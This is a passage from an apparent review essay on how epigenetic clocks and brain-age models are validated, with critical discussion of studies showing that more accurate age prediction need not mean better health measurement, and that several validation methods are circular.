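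*Epigenetic age acceleration and mortality risk prediction in US adults* (Mendy and Mersha, 2025) later found the same pattern. It compared nine clocks in 2,105 people aged 50 or over, 998 of whom died during follow-up. The clock from Zhang and colleagues had the highest correlation with chronological age, 0.90, but did not significantly predict death (hazard ratio 1.19, interval 0.92 to 1.53). GrimAge had a lower correlation with age, 0.82, but a higher hazard ratio, 1.51. However, the clock with the lowest correlation, 0.60, which uses only three DNA sites, did not predict death either, so inaccuracy was not an advantage in itself.

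### Simpler brain models and larger disease effects

In *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity*, Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025) looked for a similar effect in brain scans. They used the same 46,381 UK Biobank scans and healthy training group as their research group's comparison of neural networks.

The study compared a convolutional network with 46.2 million parameters, a transformer with 10.1 million and a ridge regression with about 1,400. The two networks used nearly raw images. The regression used 1,425 measurements that UK Biobank had extracted from the scans, such as the volume of each brain region and the thickness of the cortex.

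The researchers then calculated gaps for people with alcohol dependence, bipolar disorder, depression, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy or sleep disorders. They matched these patients to healthy people of similar age, sex, education, income, neighborhood deprivation and genetic ancestry. The matched samples ranged from 95 for Parkinson's disease to 1,146 for depression. For each condition they computed Cohen's d, the difference between the average gaps of patients and controls divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. Dividing by the standard deviation means an inaccurate model can't get a high d just by producing larger gaps for everyone.

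Ridge regression predicted age least accurately and gave the largest differences between patients and controls. The effect for depression also shrank in both networks as they got better at predicting age, whether through more training data, longer training, or choosing the most accurate of several training runs. Most other conditions showed similar patterns.

The comparison between the three models has a weakness. The regression was simpler than the networks, but it also had different inputs, and the ready-made measurements may have been what helped. A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses only ridge regression. Ridge regression minimizes the usual squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients:

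Σ(C − Ĉ)² + α Σβ²

Developers normally choose the penalty strength, α, that gives the most accurate predictions on new people. Schulz and colleagues deliberately set it higher, which they call over-regularization. They trained on samples of 5,000 people so that the effects of too much and too little penalty would be easy to see.

Age predictions were best at an α of around 1,000, but for most conditions the difference between patients and controls was largest at around 100,000. As α increased between those values, age errors rose and the disease effects grew for every condition. At still higher values, the disease effects usually declined. The researchers identified the best α for disease from the patients' results, which probably overstates its advantage a little but would not explain a steady trend across the conditions.

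They also examined which measurements each version relied on. The version that predicted age best relied heavily on local details, such as the volume of the pons (a part of the brainstem) and the contrast between gray and white matter in one region of the cortex. The version that separated patients best relied mainly on total gray matter volume and other broad measures. A strong penalty tends to have this effect because it suppresses fine distinctions between measurements and keeps the variation that many of them share. Many brain disorders cause widespread changes, so broad measures may detect them better.

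Gray matter volume alone worked about as well as the six public brain-age programs, which raises doubts about what the over-regularized model adds. A brain age that mostly reflects gray matter volume may be little more than that volume converted into years.

A larger disease effect doesn't show that a gap measures aging either. Schulz and colleagues call a model "better" when its gaps differ more between patients and matched controls. But heavy drinking can damage a brain without aging it, and a model that detects the damage well is useful even if its gap doesn't measure aging. To find out whether the gap tracks aging, researchers need other evidence, including repeated scans of the same people.

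### Why training on age discards health

Schulz and colleagues attribute their results to the training objective. To predict age accurately, a model needs features that change reliably with age and differ little between people of the same age. Features that vary with health differ a lot between such people. This variation is noise when predicting age, so training reduces the weight of these features.

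Suppose, for example, that two brain measures each change by one unit per year of age. Among people of the same age, the first has a standard deviation of 2 units, with none of the variation related to health. The second has a standard deviation of 4 units, and three-quarters of its variance comes from differences in health. A regression that predicts age weights each measure by one over its variance, 1/4 and 1/16, so the first measure gets 80% of the weight.

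Predicting age from the second measure alone gives a typical error of 4 years, and the gap between predicted and actual age has a correlation of 0.87 with health. Adding the first measure reduces the error to 1.8 years but also lowers the correlation to 0.39. Someone who already knew a patient's age and wanted to know about their health would ignore the first measure.

The choice of training sample can make this worse. UK Biobank volunteers without a diagnosis may still be ill. Their illness adds to the variation among supposedly healthy people, so training puts even less weight on the features that reveal it. If everyone in the example's training sample were truly healthy, the second measure would have a standard deviation of only 2, and both measures would get equal weight. The gap's correlation with health in the wider population would then rise from 0.39 to 0.77, and the typical error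 in predicting healthy people's ages would fall from about 1.6 years to 1.4.

In *Attributing Cohen's d*, Snel and Schulz (2026) tested this idea on real data. They trained ridge regressions on 40,000 nominally healthy people from UK Biobank, using either brain scans or substances in the blood. They then ranked the people in the training sample by the estimated change in Cohen's d if the model were retrained without each person. They used half of the patients and matched controls for the ranking and kept the other half for testing.

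When they removed the 10% of training subjects who most reduced the disease effect, Cohen's d rose in all four diseases:

- from 0.67 to 0.87 for multiple sclerosis
- from 0.33 to 0.38 for cerebrovascular disease
- from 0.60 to 1.44 for type 2 diabetes
- from 0.36 to 0.92 for chronic kidney disease

Removing the same number of people at random changed almost nothing. Accuracy on healthy people stayed the same for the brain models, while the blood models' error fell by about a year from around ten years.

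In three of the four diseases, the people removed were heavier than comparable people who stayed in the sample, and rated their own health as worse. In the diabetes analysis they also had higher levels of HbA1c, a standard measure of blood sugar control, which the model hadn't used. This is consistent with hidden illness, but the difference in HbA1c was only 0.16 standard deviations, so most of those removed probably didn't have undiagnosed diabetes. In the kidney disease analysis, the people removed didn't show the usual signs of poor health, and the largest difference was in ethnicity. Snel and Schulz call hidden illness a working hypothesis.

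The label is still chronological age, but the researchers use patients' diagnoses to choose whose ages the model learns from. They trained a separate model for each disease, so one blood sample can get different ages from the diabetes and kidney disease models. That may be a good way to detect those diseases, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a general biological age.

### How common the trade-off is

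Greater accuracy does not always make a brain-age model less useful. *A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* (Jirsaraie, Gorelik et al., 2023) covered 20 studies that compared models built from different kinds of brain data. Ten of those studies, with 55 models in total, reported both how well each model predicted age and how strongly the gap between predicted and actual age correlated with traits or conditions such as cognitive performance or schizophrenia.

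The review found essentially no relationship between accuracy and usefulness (standardized coefficient −0.02, p = 0.73). In one study the more accurate models were clearly less useful, and the others showed no substantial trend. Adding more features made models more accurate but not more useful. Ying and colleagues found something similar for aging clocks.

This result is weaker than that of Schulz and colleagues, who found that accuracy and usefulness moved in opposite directions. The difference may arise because Schulz and colleagues used one kind of scan and varied how closely the models fitted age, whereas the studies in the review mostly varied the kind of scan. An extra scan can add information about disease as well as age. The models that combined several kinds of scan were the most accurate and also gave the largest effects for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. But the evidence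 on particular diseases was thin, and for Alzheimer's it came from a single study.

Seven of the 20 studies tested only their most accurate model for usefulness. If accuracy and usefulness are unrelated, accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model. The same worry applies to reward models, which score AI systems' answers, because developers often compare them by their accuracy on held-out human judgments.

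The training method matters too. *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (2025) reports on networks trained to predict age and then retrained to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Among networks trained in the standard way, the correlation between age error and diagnostic accuracy was only 0.10, so predicting age better brought no benefit on average. With one version of contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent scans of people of similar age in similar ways, better age prediction went almost perfectly with better diagnosis (a correlation of 0.99). But this experiment tested whether what a network had learned about age was a good starting point for diagnosis. It did not test the brain-age gap, and a network can contain a lot of information about disease that its age estimate leaves out.

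Researchers also disagree about whether a deliberately inaccurate model can be a proper standard of normal aging. In 2020 Bashyam and colleagues reported that networks with a moderate fit to age distinguished patients from healthy people better than tightly fitted ones did. Hahn and colleagues raised concerns about this "loose fitting". Schulz and colleagues accept that an undertrained network may pick up disease by coincidence, from features that are still partly random, but argue that their penalized regressions are different because they are fully trained and limited only in how they can combine features.

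*Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models* draws a more moderate conclusion. It accepts that accuracy and clinical usefulness have shown no significant correlation, but denies that this makes training on the ages of healthy people inherently flawed. That seems right, since age is an easily available label and learning to predict it helps a model find many features related to aging. But it is a mistake to keep using the error in predicted age to decide which model measures aging best.

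### An assumption that data from one moment cannot test

Training on age can also go wrong when predictions are far from perfect. The weights in an age predictor reflect how useful each marker is for predicting chronological age. Using them as a guide to Δ requires the identical-association assumption, which can't be tested. The equations Sluiskes and colleagues used to simulate a true and a false marker show how much depends on this assumption.

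For the true marker X and the false marker X′ they are:

X = 1 + C + Δ + ε

X′ = 1 + C + Λ + ε′

C is chronological age, Λ is a personal difference that has nothing to do with aging, and ε and ε′ are random errors. The variances are 10 for C, 3 for Δ and for Λ, and 2 for each error. Both markers therefore have a variance of 15, and their correlation with age is the same:

10 ÷ √(10 × 15) ≈ 0.82

Once age is known, what remains of X is Δ + ε, which has a variance of 5. Its correlation with Δ is

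3 ÷ √(3 × 5) ≈ 0.77

What remains of X′ is Λ + ε′, and its correlation with Δ is zero.

If a man's marker is three units above the average for his age, a regression on either marker, corrected for age, gives him a gap of two years. If the marker is X, he is probably aging faster than his peers, and the best estimate of his Δ is 1.8 years, but if it is X′, the best estimate is zero. Researchers see only age and the marker, which have the same joint distribution in both cases, so a larger sample would not help them tell the two cases apart. They would need other data that depend on Δ, such as how long people live.

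In a second simulation, Sluiskes and colleagues created four sets of three markers. Their relationships with age looked the same in every set, but their relationships with Δ differed. In one set, the marker that changed most with age had no connection with Δ, and the marker that changed least had the strongest. Regression and Klemera and Doubal's method then captured little but noise, and giving all the markers equal weight worked better. In the set that the researchers consider most realistic, the markers' links with age were a rough guide to their links with Δ, and Klemera and Doubal's method did best. Equal weights still beat regression in that set, although the researchers note that other numbers could have reversed that order.

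There is some evidence that the assumption fails in real DNA data. Sluiskes and colleagues point out that the DNA sites with the largest weights in PhenoAge, a second-generation clock, did not correlate with chronological age. There would be no reason to include them in a clock trained to predict age.

### When random weights do as well

Sluiskes and colleagues then used data from real people in the Leiden Longevity Study, a Dutch study of long-lived families. They analyzed blood samples from 2,267 people, who were children of long-lived parents or those children's partners and were 59 years old on average. Over a median follow-up of about 16 years, 309 of them died. The candidate markers were 59 measurements of blood metabolism, of the kind that could go into a first-generation clock.

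The researchers estimated Δ in four ways and checked how strongly each estimate predicted death:

1. They fitted a ridge regression for age to all 59 measurements.
2. They fitted an ordinary regression to the 26 measurements that were significantly correlated with age.
3. They gave those 26 measurements equal weights, keeping only the plus and minus signs from the ordinary regression.
4. They kept the same signs but drew the sizes of the weights at random, and repeated this 1,000 times.

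Ridge regression predicted age best, with a typical error of 6.01 years versus 6.18 for ordinary regression, but its estimate of Δ was less strongly associated with death. Equal weights predicted death about as well as ordinary regression. More than half of the 1,000 random sets of weights predicted death better than ridge regression, and a substantial share also did better than ordinary regression.

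Sluiskes and colleagues present the ridge result as an example of the biomarker paradox, but the gaps between predicted and actual age were still large. People's ages in the study had a standard deviation of 6.7 years, so a model that guessed the average age for everyone would have had a typical error of 6.7 years. The ridge model's error was 6.01 years, so it explained only about a fifth of the variation in age. The problem is more likely that its weights were poor guides to Δ.

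The comparison with ridge regression also changes two things at once, because the ridge model included 33 measurements that the other methods left out. A cleaner comparison, among the methods that used the same 26 measurements, suggests that once researchers had chosen the markers and the signs of their weights, fitting the sizes of those weights to age added little or nothing. This result comes from one data set of modest size, and Sluiskes and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not as proof that the same holds for DNA marks or brain scans.

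### Why clocks trained on age still predict death

Many first-generation clocks predict death, so their weights can't be completely uninformative. Sluiskes and colleagues attribute the clocks' predictive ability to the signs of the weights, which are usually the same for Δ as for age. A sum of many markers with the right signs tends to increase with Δ, whatever the exact weights. In the Leiden data, a higher score on any of the 1,000 random combinations was associated with a higher risk of death.

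The results of a large Scottish comparison roughly fit this explanation. *An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks* (Mavrommatis, Belsky and colleagues, 2025) followed 18,859 people for ten years. Four of the seven first-generation clocks significantly predicted death. But after adjustment for smoking, weight and other risk factors, first-generation clocks accounted for only nine of the 176 significant associations between a clock and a disease. Across all the diseases, their effects averaged about half the size of GrimAge's.

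Even the direction in which a marker appears to change with age may mislead, because the people who age worst die first. Suppose that high levels of some substance kill many people in their seventies. Those who survive to 90 will mostly have low levels, so the substance may appear to fall with age even though it is harmful. Sluiskes and colleagues cite work by Nelson and colleagues showing that, because of this selection, using data from a single point in time to find true markers of aging can work worse than choosing markers at random.

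Sluiskes and colleagues recommend using follow-up data, such as deaths, wherever they exist, even if the sample is much smaller. They would still allow age-only data to be used to narrow a long list of candidate markers, but advise against using or interpreting the sizes of the weights.

Some developers now build separate predictors for chronological and biological age. Bernabeu, McCartney and colleagues (2023), in *Refining epigenetic prediction of chronological and biological age*, trained one predictor on the ages of 24,674 people and suggest it could be useful in forensics. In an independent sample, half of its predictions were within 1.7 years of the person's actual age. For biological age, they trained a second predictor on deaths, and its association with survival was slightly stronger than GrimAge's. The second predictor's score is not an age in years, and it depends on who else is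 in the study because the researchers scale the inputs within each data set.

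## How validation can assume its own answer

Researchers can't compare an aging clock's output with a person's true biological age, so they test clocks in other ways, such as checking whether several clocks agree or whether a clock's output falls after a treatment expected to slow aging. Some of these tests are circular. Their standard of correctness depends on the model, data or assumption being tested, so a useless measure can pass.

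Validation can assume its own answer in at least four ways. The true answer can get into the score, one model can produce the labels for another, clocks can agree because they share an error, or researchers can assume the effect they want to detect.

### A correction that uses the true age

The offset method, which corrects the tendency of brain-age models to make old people look too young, has the person's real age in its formula:

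corrected age = predicted age + C − (αC + β)

C is chronological age, and αC + β is the best-fitting line when researchers plot predicted age against C.

Suppose a model extracts no useful information from the scans and predicts the sample's average age, 64, for everyone. The line is then flat, with α = 0 and β = 64, and the formula gives 64 + C − 64, which is C. The correction makes every prediction exactly right, even though the scans contributed nothing.

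Real models do better than that, but the correction still flatters them. For an ordinary linear regression that explains a share R² of the variation in age, the share after correction is

corrected R² = 1 − R²(1 − R²)

The corrected R² is never below 0.75. It is lowest for a model that explains half of the variation, and it rises again as the model gets worse, reaching 0.91 for a model that explains only 10%.

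In *Mind the gap* (2022), de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues used scans from 37,156 people in UK Biobank and found an R² of 0.53 before the correction and 0.76 after it, close to the 0.75 that the formula gives. The average error fell from 4.1 years to 3.0. To degrade the training data, they then shuffled the ages of 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the people. The models trained on the most shuffled data were the least accurate before correction and improved the most after it.

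Testing on new people does not solve the problem. When de Lange and colleagues fitted the line on one half of the sample and used it to correct predictions in the other half, R² still rose from 0.52 to 0.76, because the formula included each new person's real age. Some researchers report accuracy before correction and then correct only the gaps. That avoids inflating the accuracy figure, but the corrected gaps are the same either way. De Lange and colleagues cite Butler and colleagues on this hidden inflation.

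The correction is still useful for comparing patients with healthy people, which requires gaps that don't depend on age. But the corrected accuracy shouldn't be presented as evidence that the model works. Cole's method, which rescales the predictions without adding anyone's real age, shows how much of the improvement is artificial. In the UK Biobank data, it would leave the correlation with age at 0.73 and raise the typical error from about 5.2 years to about 7.1.

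### Labels from another model

Circularity is harder to remove when there are no labels. Parkinson's disease mainly affects brain regions that control movement, and Alzheimer's disease affects regions involved in memory, so some researchers would like an age for each region instead of one for the whole brain. But each person has only one recorded age, and if a network learns to predict it from every region, the differences between regions tend to disappear.

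Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReBA-Pred-Net*, therefore used one network to make labels for another:

1. They trained a "teacher" network to predict chronological age from whole-brain scans of 6,530 healthy people, and then froze it.
2. They replaced everything in a scan except one region with faint noise, and recorded the age that the teacher gave. They did this for each of 48 regions.
3. They adjusted some of these ages, depending on how much the teacher's whole-brain estimate changed on average when they hid the region.
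4. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the adjusted ages. A penalty discouraged it from giving different ages to regions with related functions, such as those involved in vision.

The teacher was trained on whole brains, and no independent evidence shows that its output for one region surrounded by noise is that region's age. A student that matched the teacher's labels perfectly would also reproduce their errors. The penalty also builds in the assumption that the visual regions age together, so anyone who later used the student to test this would get an answer already biased toward yes.

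Shao and colleagues recognize that they can't calculate an ordinary error without true regional ages, so they propose two indirect measures. The first, Healthy Control Similarity, compares the distribution of gaps among the healthy people in the training data with the distribution among 1,057 other healthy people. The score is high if the distributions are similar. It averaged 73%, and they interpret a higher score as a sign of "more accurate predictions".

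The measure reflects consistency. A program that ignored the scans and added a random number to each person's age would score close to 100%, as long as it drew the random numbers in the same way for both groups. So would a program that overestimated the age of everyone's hippocampus by ten years. The measure is useful for detecting that a model fails on scans from new hospitals, but it can't show that any regional age is right. The final regional ages also contain the person's real age, because they go through the offset correction.

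The other measure, Neuro Disease Correlation, is much better because it uses doctors' diagnoses. Shao and colleagues listed in advance the regions each disease is known to affect, then checked whether those regions looked old in patients. For the four regions linked to Parkinson's disease, the score was about 60% in 326 patients with Parkinson's and about 20% in both healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's. For the Alzheimer's regions, it was about 71% in Alzheimer's patients, 40% in Parkinson's patients and 30% in healthy people. Each patient group scored highest in the regions for its own disease. This would be hard to explain by a scanner difference that made one group's whole brain look older.

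The student also did better on this test than the labels it was trained on. The difference between Parkinson's patients and healthy people was 37.5 percentage points for the student, but only 6.2 points for the teacher's adjusted ages. So the student wasn't just reproducing the teacher's mistakes, although it isn't clear why the extra training helped so much.

Even so, these results are evidence that the model detects disease, not that its numbers are ages. The score for each region is 1/(1 + e^−gap), which is 0.5 for a gap of zero, 0.88 for a gap of two years and 0.99 for a gap of five. A gap of 20 years scores almost the same as a gap of five, so the score depends mostly on how many regions look older than the person and very little on how much older. Healthy people would score about 50% if their gaps were centered on zero. They actually scored 20% and 30%, which suggests that the model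 underestimated the age of these regions in most of them.

The disease score was also sensitive to three settings in the training procedure, and the published results use values close to the best ones. If the researchers chose those values by looking at the patients' scores, the patients no longer provided an independent test.

Shao and colleagues suggest that Parkinson's patients with unexpectedly low scores may be at an early stage, and that healthy people with unexpectedly high scores may be developing the disease without knowing it. Both explanations are plausible, and following these people for several years could confirm them. Until then, they make it hard to count any individual score against the model. Shao and colleagues call their validation "necessary but not sufficient" and argue that the aim is to find abnormal regions, not to recover a true regional age. That aim is reasonable,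 but it doesn't require expressing the result in years.

### Clocks that share their errors

Agreement between two independent witnesses is good evidence. Agreement between two clocks is weaker evidence if the same thing can mislead both of them. Suppose that two clocks measure how old people are for their age, and that each gives

Δ + S + e

Δ is the aging divergence that researchers want to measure. S is an artifact that affects both clocks equally, such as an infection that changed the blood sample. The random error e is separate for each clock. The correlation between the clocks is then

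(variance of Δ + variance of S) ÷ (variance of Δ + variance of S + variance of e)

Three very different situations give the same answer:

| Variance of Δ | Variance of S | Variance of e | Correlation between the clocks | Correlation of each clock with Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the last row, the clocks don't measure Δ at all, but they agree with each other as well as they do in the first row. Adding more clocks of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because averaging 12 of them nearly eliminates the random error but leaves S unchanged. In the middle row, the average would have a correlation of 0.69 with Δ, up from 0.58 for a single clock. In the last row, the correlation would still be zero. AI systems that grade other AI systems can share errors in a similar way.

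Disagreement between clocks is easier to interpret than agreement. If two clocks hardly correlate once researchers account for chronological age, at least one of them measures Δ poorly. So the weak agreement among six public brain-age programs counts against them more than strong agreement would have counted for them.

Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks*, used disagreement in this way. They reanalyzed three studies in which one clock had shown a significant fall in biological age after a treatment:

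- an eight-week program of diet, exercise and supplements, with 19 people
- two years of folic acid and vitamin B12, with 14 women
- 18 months of a low-carbohydrate diet and exercise, with 30 people

None of the 11 other clocks calculated for each study fell significantly. In the vitamin study, 10 of the 11 moved in the opposite direction. In the eight-week study, even the original result was no longer significant (p = 0.09).

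If a treatment did nothing and 12 clocks were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them changed significantly in either direction. The clocks overlap, so the real chance is lower, but researchers who can choose among many clocks and report one will often find a significant change. The reanalysis shows that these three findings are fragile, but the treatments may still have had an effect, since studies with 14 to 30 people can easily miss a small one. Borrus and colleagues also acknowledge that a treatment may affect one aspect of aging that only one clock measures. A change in only one clock could be such an effect or noise, so they ask for a replication or a biological explanation before anyone believes it.

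Nobody has a treatment that definitely slows human aging, so Borrus and colleagues used harmful events to find out what a genuine change in biological age looks like. Surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19 all have known links with death. The researchers reason that a clock able to detect a fall in biological age should also detect a rise, so these events can serve as positive controls, cases in which a working test should give a positive result.

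At least four of the 12 clocks rose significantly after each event. Clocks trained on mortality or the pace of aging did so in 16 of 18 tests, compared with three of 18 for first-generation clocks, one of which fell after cancer treatment. Clocks designed to be more reliable also rose more often, in 12 of 18 tests compared with seven of 18 for the others. This group includes DunedinPACE, which was designed to be more reliable than its predecessor, and the PC clocks. PC clocks are older clocks retrained to use broad patterns across many DNA sites, so they are less sensitive to errors at any one site. Repeat measurements of the same person differ by 0.3 to 0.8 years with PC clocks and by 0.9 to 2.4 years with the originals.

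Borrus and colleagues therefore propose three criteria for trusting a result:

1. The reliable clocks change.
2. The clocks trained on mortality or the pace of aging change.
3. Several clocks change in the same direction.

They also recommend averaging the clocks. The average rose significantly after all three harmful events and did not change significantly in any of the three studies with a single-clock finding.

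The case for agreement between the clocks rests partly on data from untreated people. In three groups that gave blood twice, one to ten years apart, changes in the reliable clocks had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another, compared with 0.20 for the less reliable clocks. The correlation between GrimAge and PhenoAge was 0.83 for the PC versions and 0.41 for the originals. Random noise should not make changes in different clocks correlate, so the reliable clocks must be picking up something in common.

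The example with S shows why that something may not be aging. Reducing the variance of e from 1 to 0.5 raises the correlation between the two clocks from 0.67 to 0.80 in every row of the table, including the row with no Δ. The 12 clocks are also less varied than their number suggests, because they are six clocks in two versions each. Five of the reliable clocks use the same 78,464 DNA sites.

Borrus and colleagues checked whether these common sites explained the agreement. DunedinPACE uses far fewer sites, yet its changes correlated better with the PC clocks than with the original ones. This is fair evidence that the sites don't fully explain the agreement. But DunedinPACE uses the same blood sample as the others, so a change in the blood could still affect all of them.

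The mix of white cells is an obvious candidate, since it changes during illness. Borrus and colleagues estimated the cell mix in each sample and calculated how much smaller the clocks' changes became after adjusting for it:

| Event or treatment | People | Time between samples | Median reduction in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major surgery | 30 | 1 day | 77% |
| Radiotherapy, with or without chemotherapy | 72 | Months | 73% |
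| COVID-19 infection | 35 | 1–2 months | 0% |
| Standard Mediterranean diet | 81 | 2 years | 34% |
| Mediterranean diet with more plants and less red meat | 87 | 2 years | 31% |

Most of the rise after surgery and cancer treatment reflected a change in the mix of blood cells, while the rise after COVID-19 did not. Borrus and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the results, because the clocks also rely partly on the cell mix to predict death. That is a good defense of the clocks as measures of health, but it doesn't settle whether biological age should include the cell mix.

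The surgery result is also ambiguous. The second blood sample came only a day later, and earlier research found that increases in estimated age after stressful events can reverse. The result could mean that surgery briefly makes people biologically older, or that the clocks respond to acute stress. The positive controls show that some clocks detect serious harm and others usually miss it, but they don't show that the harm is aging.

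In a simulation in the same paper, Borrus and colleagues gave 200 imaginary people a true biological age, calculated clock scores from it with different amounts of error, and found that the more reliable clocks could detect smaller treatment effects. The simulated clocks all measured biological age because the researchers built them to. The result is useful for planning the size of a trial, but it can't show whether real clocks contain Δ either.

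Three groups met all three criteria: one on each of the two Mediterranean diets, and 24 people in a three-week alcohol treatment program. Borrus and colleagues call these "true positives", citing other evidence that the treatments improve health. They add that the criteria separate biological signals from noise but do not show that a signal is related to how long people live.

### Treatments assumed to slow aging

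The same Yale laboratory, which also developed the PC clocks, carried out a larger comparison in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 51 studies of treatments proposed to extend life or health, including drugs, diets, supplements and medical procedures. They calculated 16 clocks from blood samples taken before and after each treatment.

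By the published counts, which total 50, 19 treatments significantly lowered epigenetic age across the 16 clocks, five raised it and 26 had no significant effect. After correction for the number of tests, 13 treatments still significantly lowered it and three still raised it. DunedinPACE fell significantly after 16 treatments and rose after one, while the original first-generation clocks occasionally rose or fell with no clear pattern.

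Sehgal and colleagues wanted to know which clocks respond to treatment. They reasoned that all the treatments were meant to reduce biological age or its harmful effects, so a responsive clock "should show a significant decrease" when they pooled the results. The reliable second-generation clocks and DunedinPACE did, and the researchers recommended these clocks for future trials.

This reasoning assumes that the treatments work on average. Suppose that only three of ten treatments slow aging. Clock A falls after exactly those three. Clock B falls after eight, because it responds to inflammation and eight of the treatments reduce inflammation. Clock A is correct for all ten treatments and clock B is wrong for at least five, but counting significant decreases ranks clock B first.

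The reasoning becomes circular when researchers use treatments to validate the clocks and also use the clocks to judge the treatments. Sehgal and colleagues propose that a treatment with a genuine effect should change similar clocks by a similar amount, and do so again in a second study. Drugs that block TNF, an inflammatory signal, passed this test in patients with arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease, and so did two Mediterranean diets. But the clocks and the treatments could both wrongly appear to work if the treatments change something in the blood that the clocks track but that has no effect on aging.

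The significance tests for individual treatments have a related weakness. For each treatment, the researchers tested whether the 16 clocks' average change differed from zero. This treats the clocks as independent evidence, although they all use the same people's blood. If participants in a small study were recovering from winter colds when they gave their first sample, many clocks could fall together, and the test would make this look like strong evidence for the treatment.

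Sehgal and colleagues have several good replies. A clock that never changes can't be useful in a trial, so responsiveness is necessary even if it isn't enough. They also examined four untreated groups and nine groups that went through harmful events. The clocks rose by an average of 0.14 standard deviations after harmful events, fell by 0.06 after treatments and did not change significantly in the untreated groups, so the passage of time alone probably doesn't explain the results. Requiring a second study also gives some protection against chance. Five studies of senolytics, drugs meant to clear out aged cells, failed this requirement because different clocks moved in different directions and one clock reversed direction between studies.

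The average effect of treatment was small, however, at 0.06 standard deviations. Sehgal and colleagues equate 0.2 standard deviations with about one year for the most common clocks, so the effect was roughly four months. Effects were larger in the ten studies of people with a disease. The researchers suggest that these people may have had more room to improve, but patients also tend to start treatment when they feel worst, and some would have improved anyway. A comparison with untreated patients would separate these explanations.

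The paper also warns that training a clock on risk factors can itself create a response to a drug. GrimAge's second version includes a DNA-based estimate of C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation. A drug that reduces inflammation can therefore lower the clock's age estimate without slowing aging, which may partly explain why the anti-TNF drugs did so well. As evidence independent of the clocks, the paper cites research in which such drugs extended the lives of mice.

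When only one clock changes after a treatment, there is no ground truth to show whether the change is real, so the interpretation depends on prior belief about that clock, based mainly on how often it agreed with the others before. For most clocks, Sehgal and colleagues suspected that such a result was a false positive. DunedinPACE was the only clock to change in about a sixth of its significant results, but they suggest that it may simply be the most sensitive clock. This could be true, since it had never contradicted the majority.

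### Brain age compared with repeat scans and test scores

A better test checks the model against something researchers can measure without it. For example, if a high brain age means that someone's brain is aging fast, a second scan a few years later should show more change than usual.

Vidal-Pineiro, Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *Individual variations in 'brain age' relate to early-life factors* (2021). They trained a brain-age model on 38,682 people in UK Biobank and applied it to 1,372 others who had two scans about 2.3 years apart. They then repeated the test with a different type of model, and with 1,500 people from a group of European studies called Lifebrain, some of whom had scans up to 11 years apart.

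People with larger gaps did not go on to age faster. In UK Biobank, the gap grew slightly more slowly, by 0.016 years per year, for each extra year of gap, and the other two analyses found no significant relationship. If a 65-year-old's gap of five years had built up steadily since age 20, it would be growing by about 0.11 years per year, or 0.022 for each year of gap. Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues had large enough samples to rule out anything above 0.010 for each year of gap.

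This comparison uses the brain-age model for both the gap and its change, so it isn't a fully independent test. The researchers therefore also compared the gap with a summary of the physical changes between the two scans, and again found no relationship. Two individual measures were exceptions, as the brain's fluid-filled spaces and small areas of white matter damage grew more in people with larger gaps. The change in brain age between two scans did track the physical changes, so a brain-age model may be useful when researchers scan people repeatedly.

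Each extra kilogram of birth weight went with a brain age 0.7 years lower, but birth weight had no connection with how fast the gap changed. A genetic score for brain age also predicted the gap. Birth weight explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap, and the genetic score about 2%. The rest could come from injuries or illnesses decades ago, which Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues did not investigate. Their results count strongly against reading a single high brain age as a sign that the brain is aging fast now, though it could still reflect old damage.

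*Reconsidering Brain Age*, a 2026 preprint, extends this criticism. It starts from the fact that training on age discards differences between people. The researchers trained two kinds of model on data from 42,590 people in UK Biobank and tested the models in two ways.

The first test used birth weight again. The models estimated higher brain ages for people with low birth weight, which many researchers would interpret as accelerated aging, but repeat scans showed no evidence that these people's brains were changing faster. The second test used tau, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease and can be detected with a different type of scan. A good measure of brain aging should be higher in people with a lot of tau, but a single measurement of the hippocampus identified these people better than the brain-age gap did.

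The preprint concludes that the gap "should not be interpreted as a marker of brain aging or brain health". The evidence for the claim about brain aging is good, but the claim about brain health goes too far. The hippocampus is among the structures Alzheimer's disease damages early, so a measure of the whole brain could do worse than the hippocampus in this test and still reflect general health. The supplement to *Reconsidering Brain Age* describes the tests as a proof of concept. It also explains that some people had their tau scan and brain scan at different times, so the researchers used a model to estimate their tau on the day of the brain scan. An outside standard can involve modeling too, but this model did not use brain age, so there is no obvious reason its errors would make the brain-age gap look better or worse.

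Scores on cognitive tests provide another standard. In *Brain age has limited utility as a biomarker for capturing fluid cognition*, Tetereva and Pat studied 504 people aged 36 to 100 and built 26 brain-age models from different kinds of scan. Fluid cognition covers abilities such as memory, attention and quick thinking, which tend to decline with age. Chronological age alone explained 32% of the differences in fluid cognition scores, and adding brain age explained at most another 1.6%.

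Tetereva and Pat trained models to predict cognition directly from the scans. When tested on new people, these models explained up to about 11 percentage points more of the variation in cognition than age and brain age did together. Models trained on cognition should be expected to do better, but the gap shows how much information about cognition the age-trained models had left out.

Their results could also mislead anyone who skips the comparison with chronological age, because the uncorrected gaps from the least accurate models explained the most variation in cognition. A model that predicted 50 for everyone would give a 70-year-old a gap of −20 and a 40-year-old a gap of +10. These gaps are just 50 minus the person's age, so they would predict cognition exactly as well as age does. Here too, the person's real age gets into the score and makes a poor model look informative.

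Brain age did no better on another outside standard. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study that shares its title with the paper on age correction, compared brain-age models trained on 53,542 people with models trained directly on outcomes related to Alzheimer's dementia. The brain-age gap predicted these outcomes poorly. Brain-age models matched the directly trained models only when the researchers retrained them on the outcomes and used their internal measurements instead of the single number.

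### Deaths among new people

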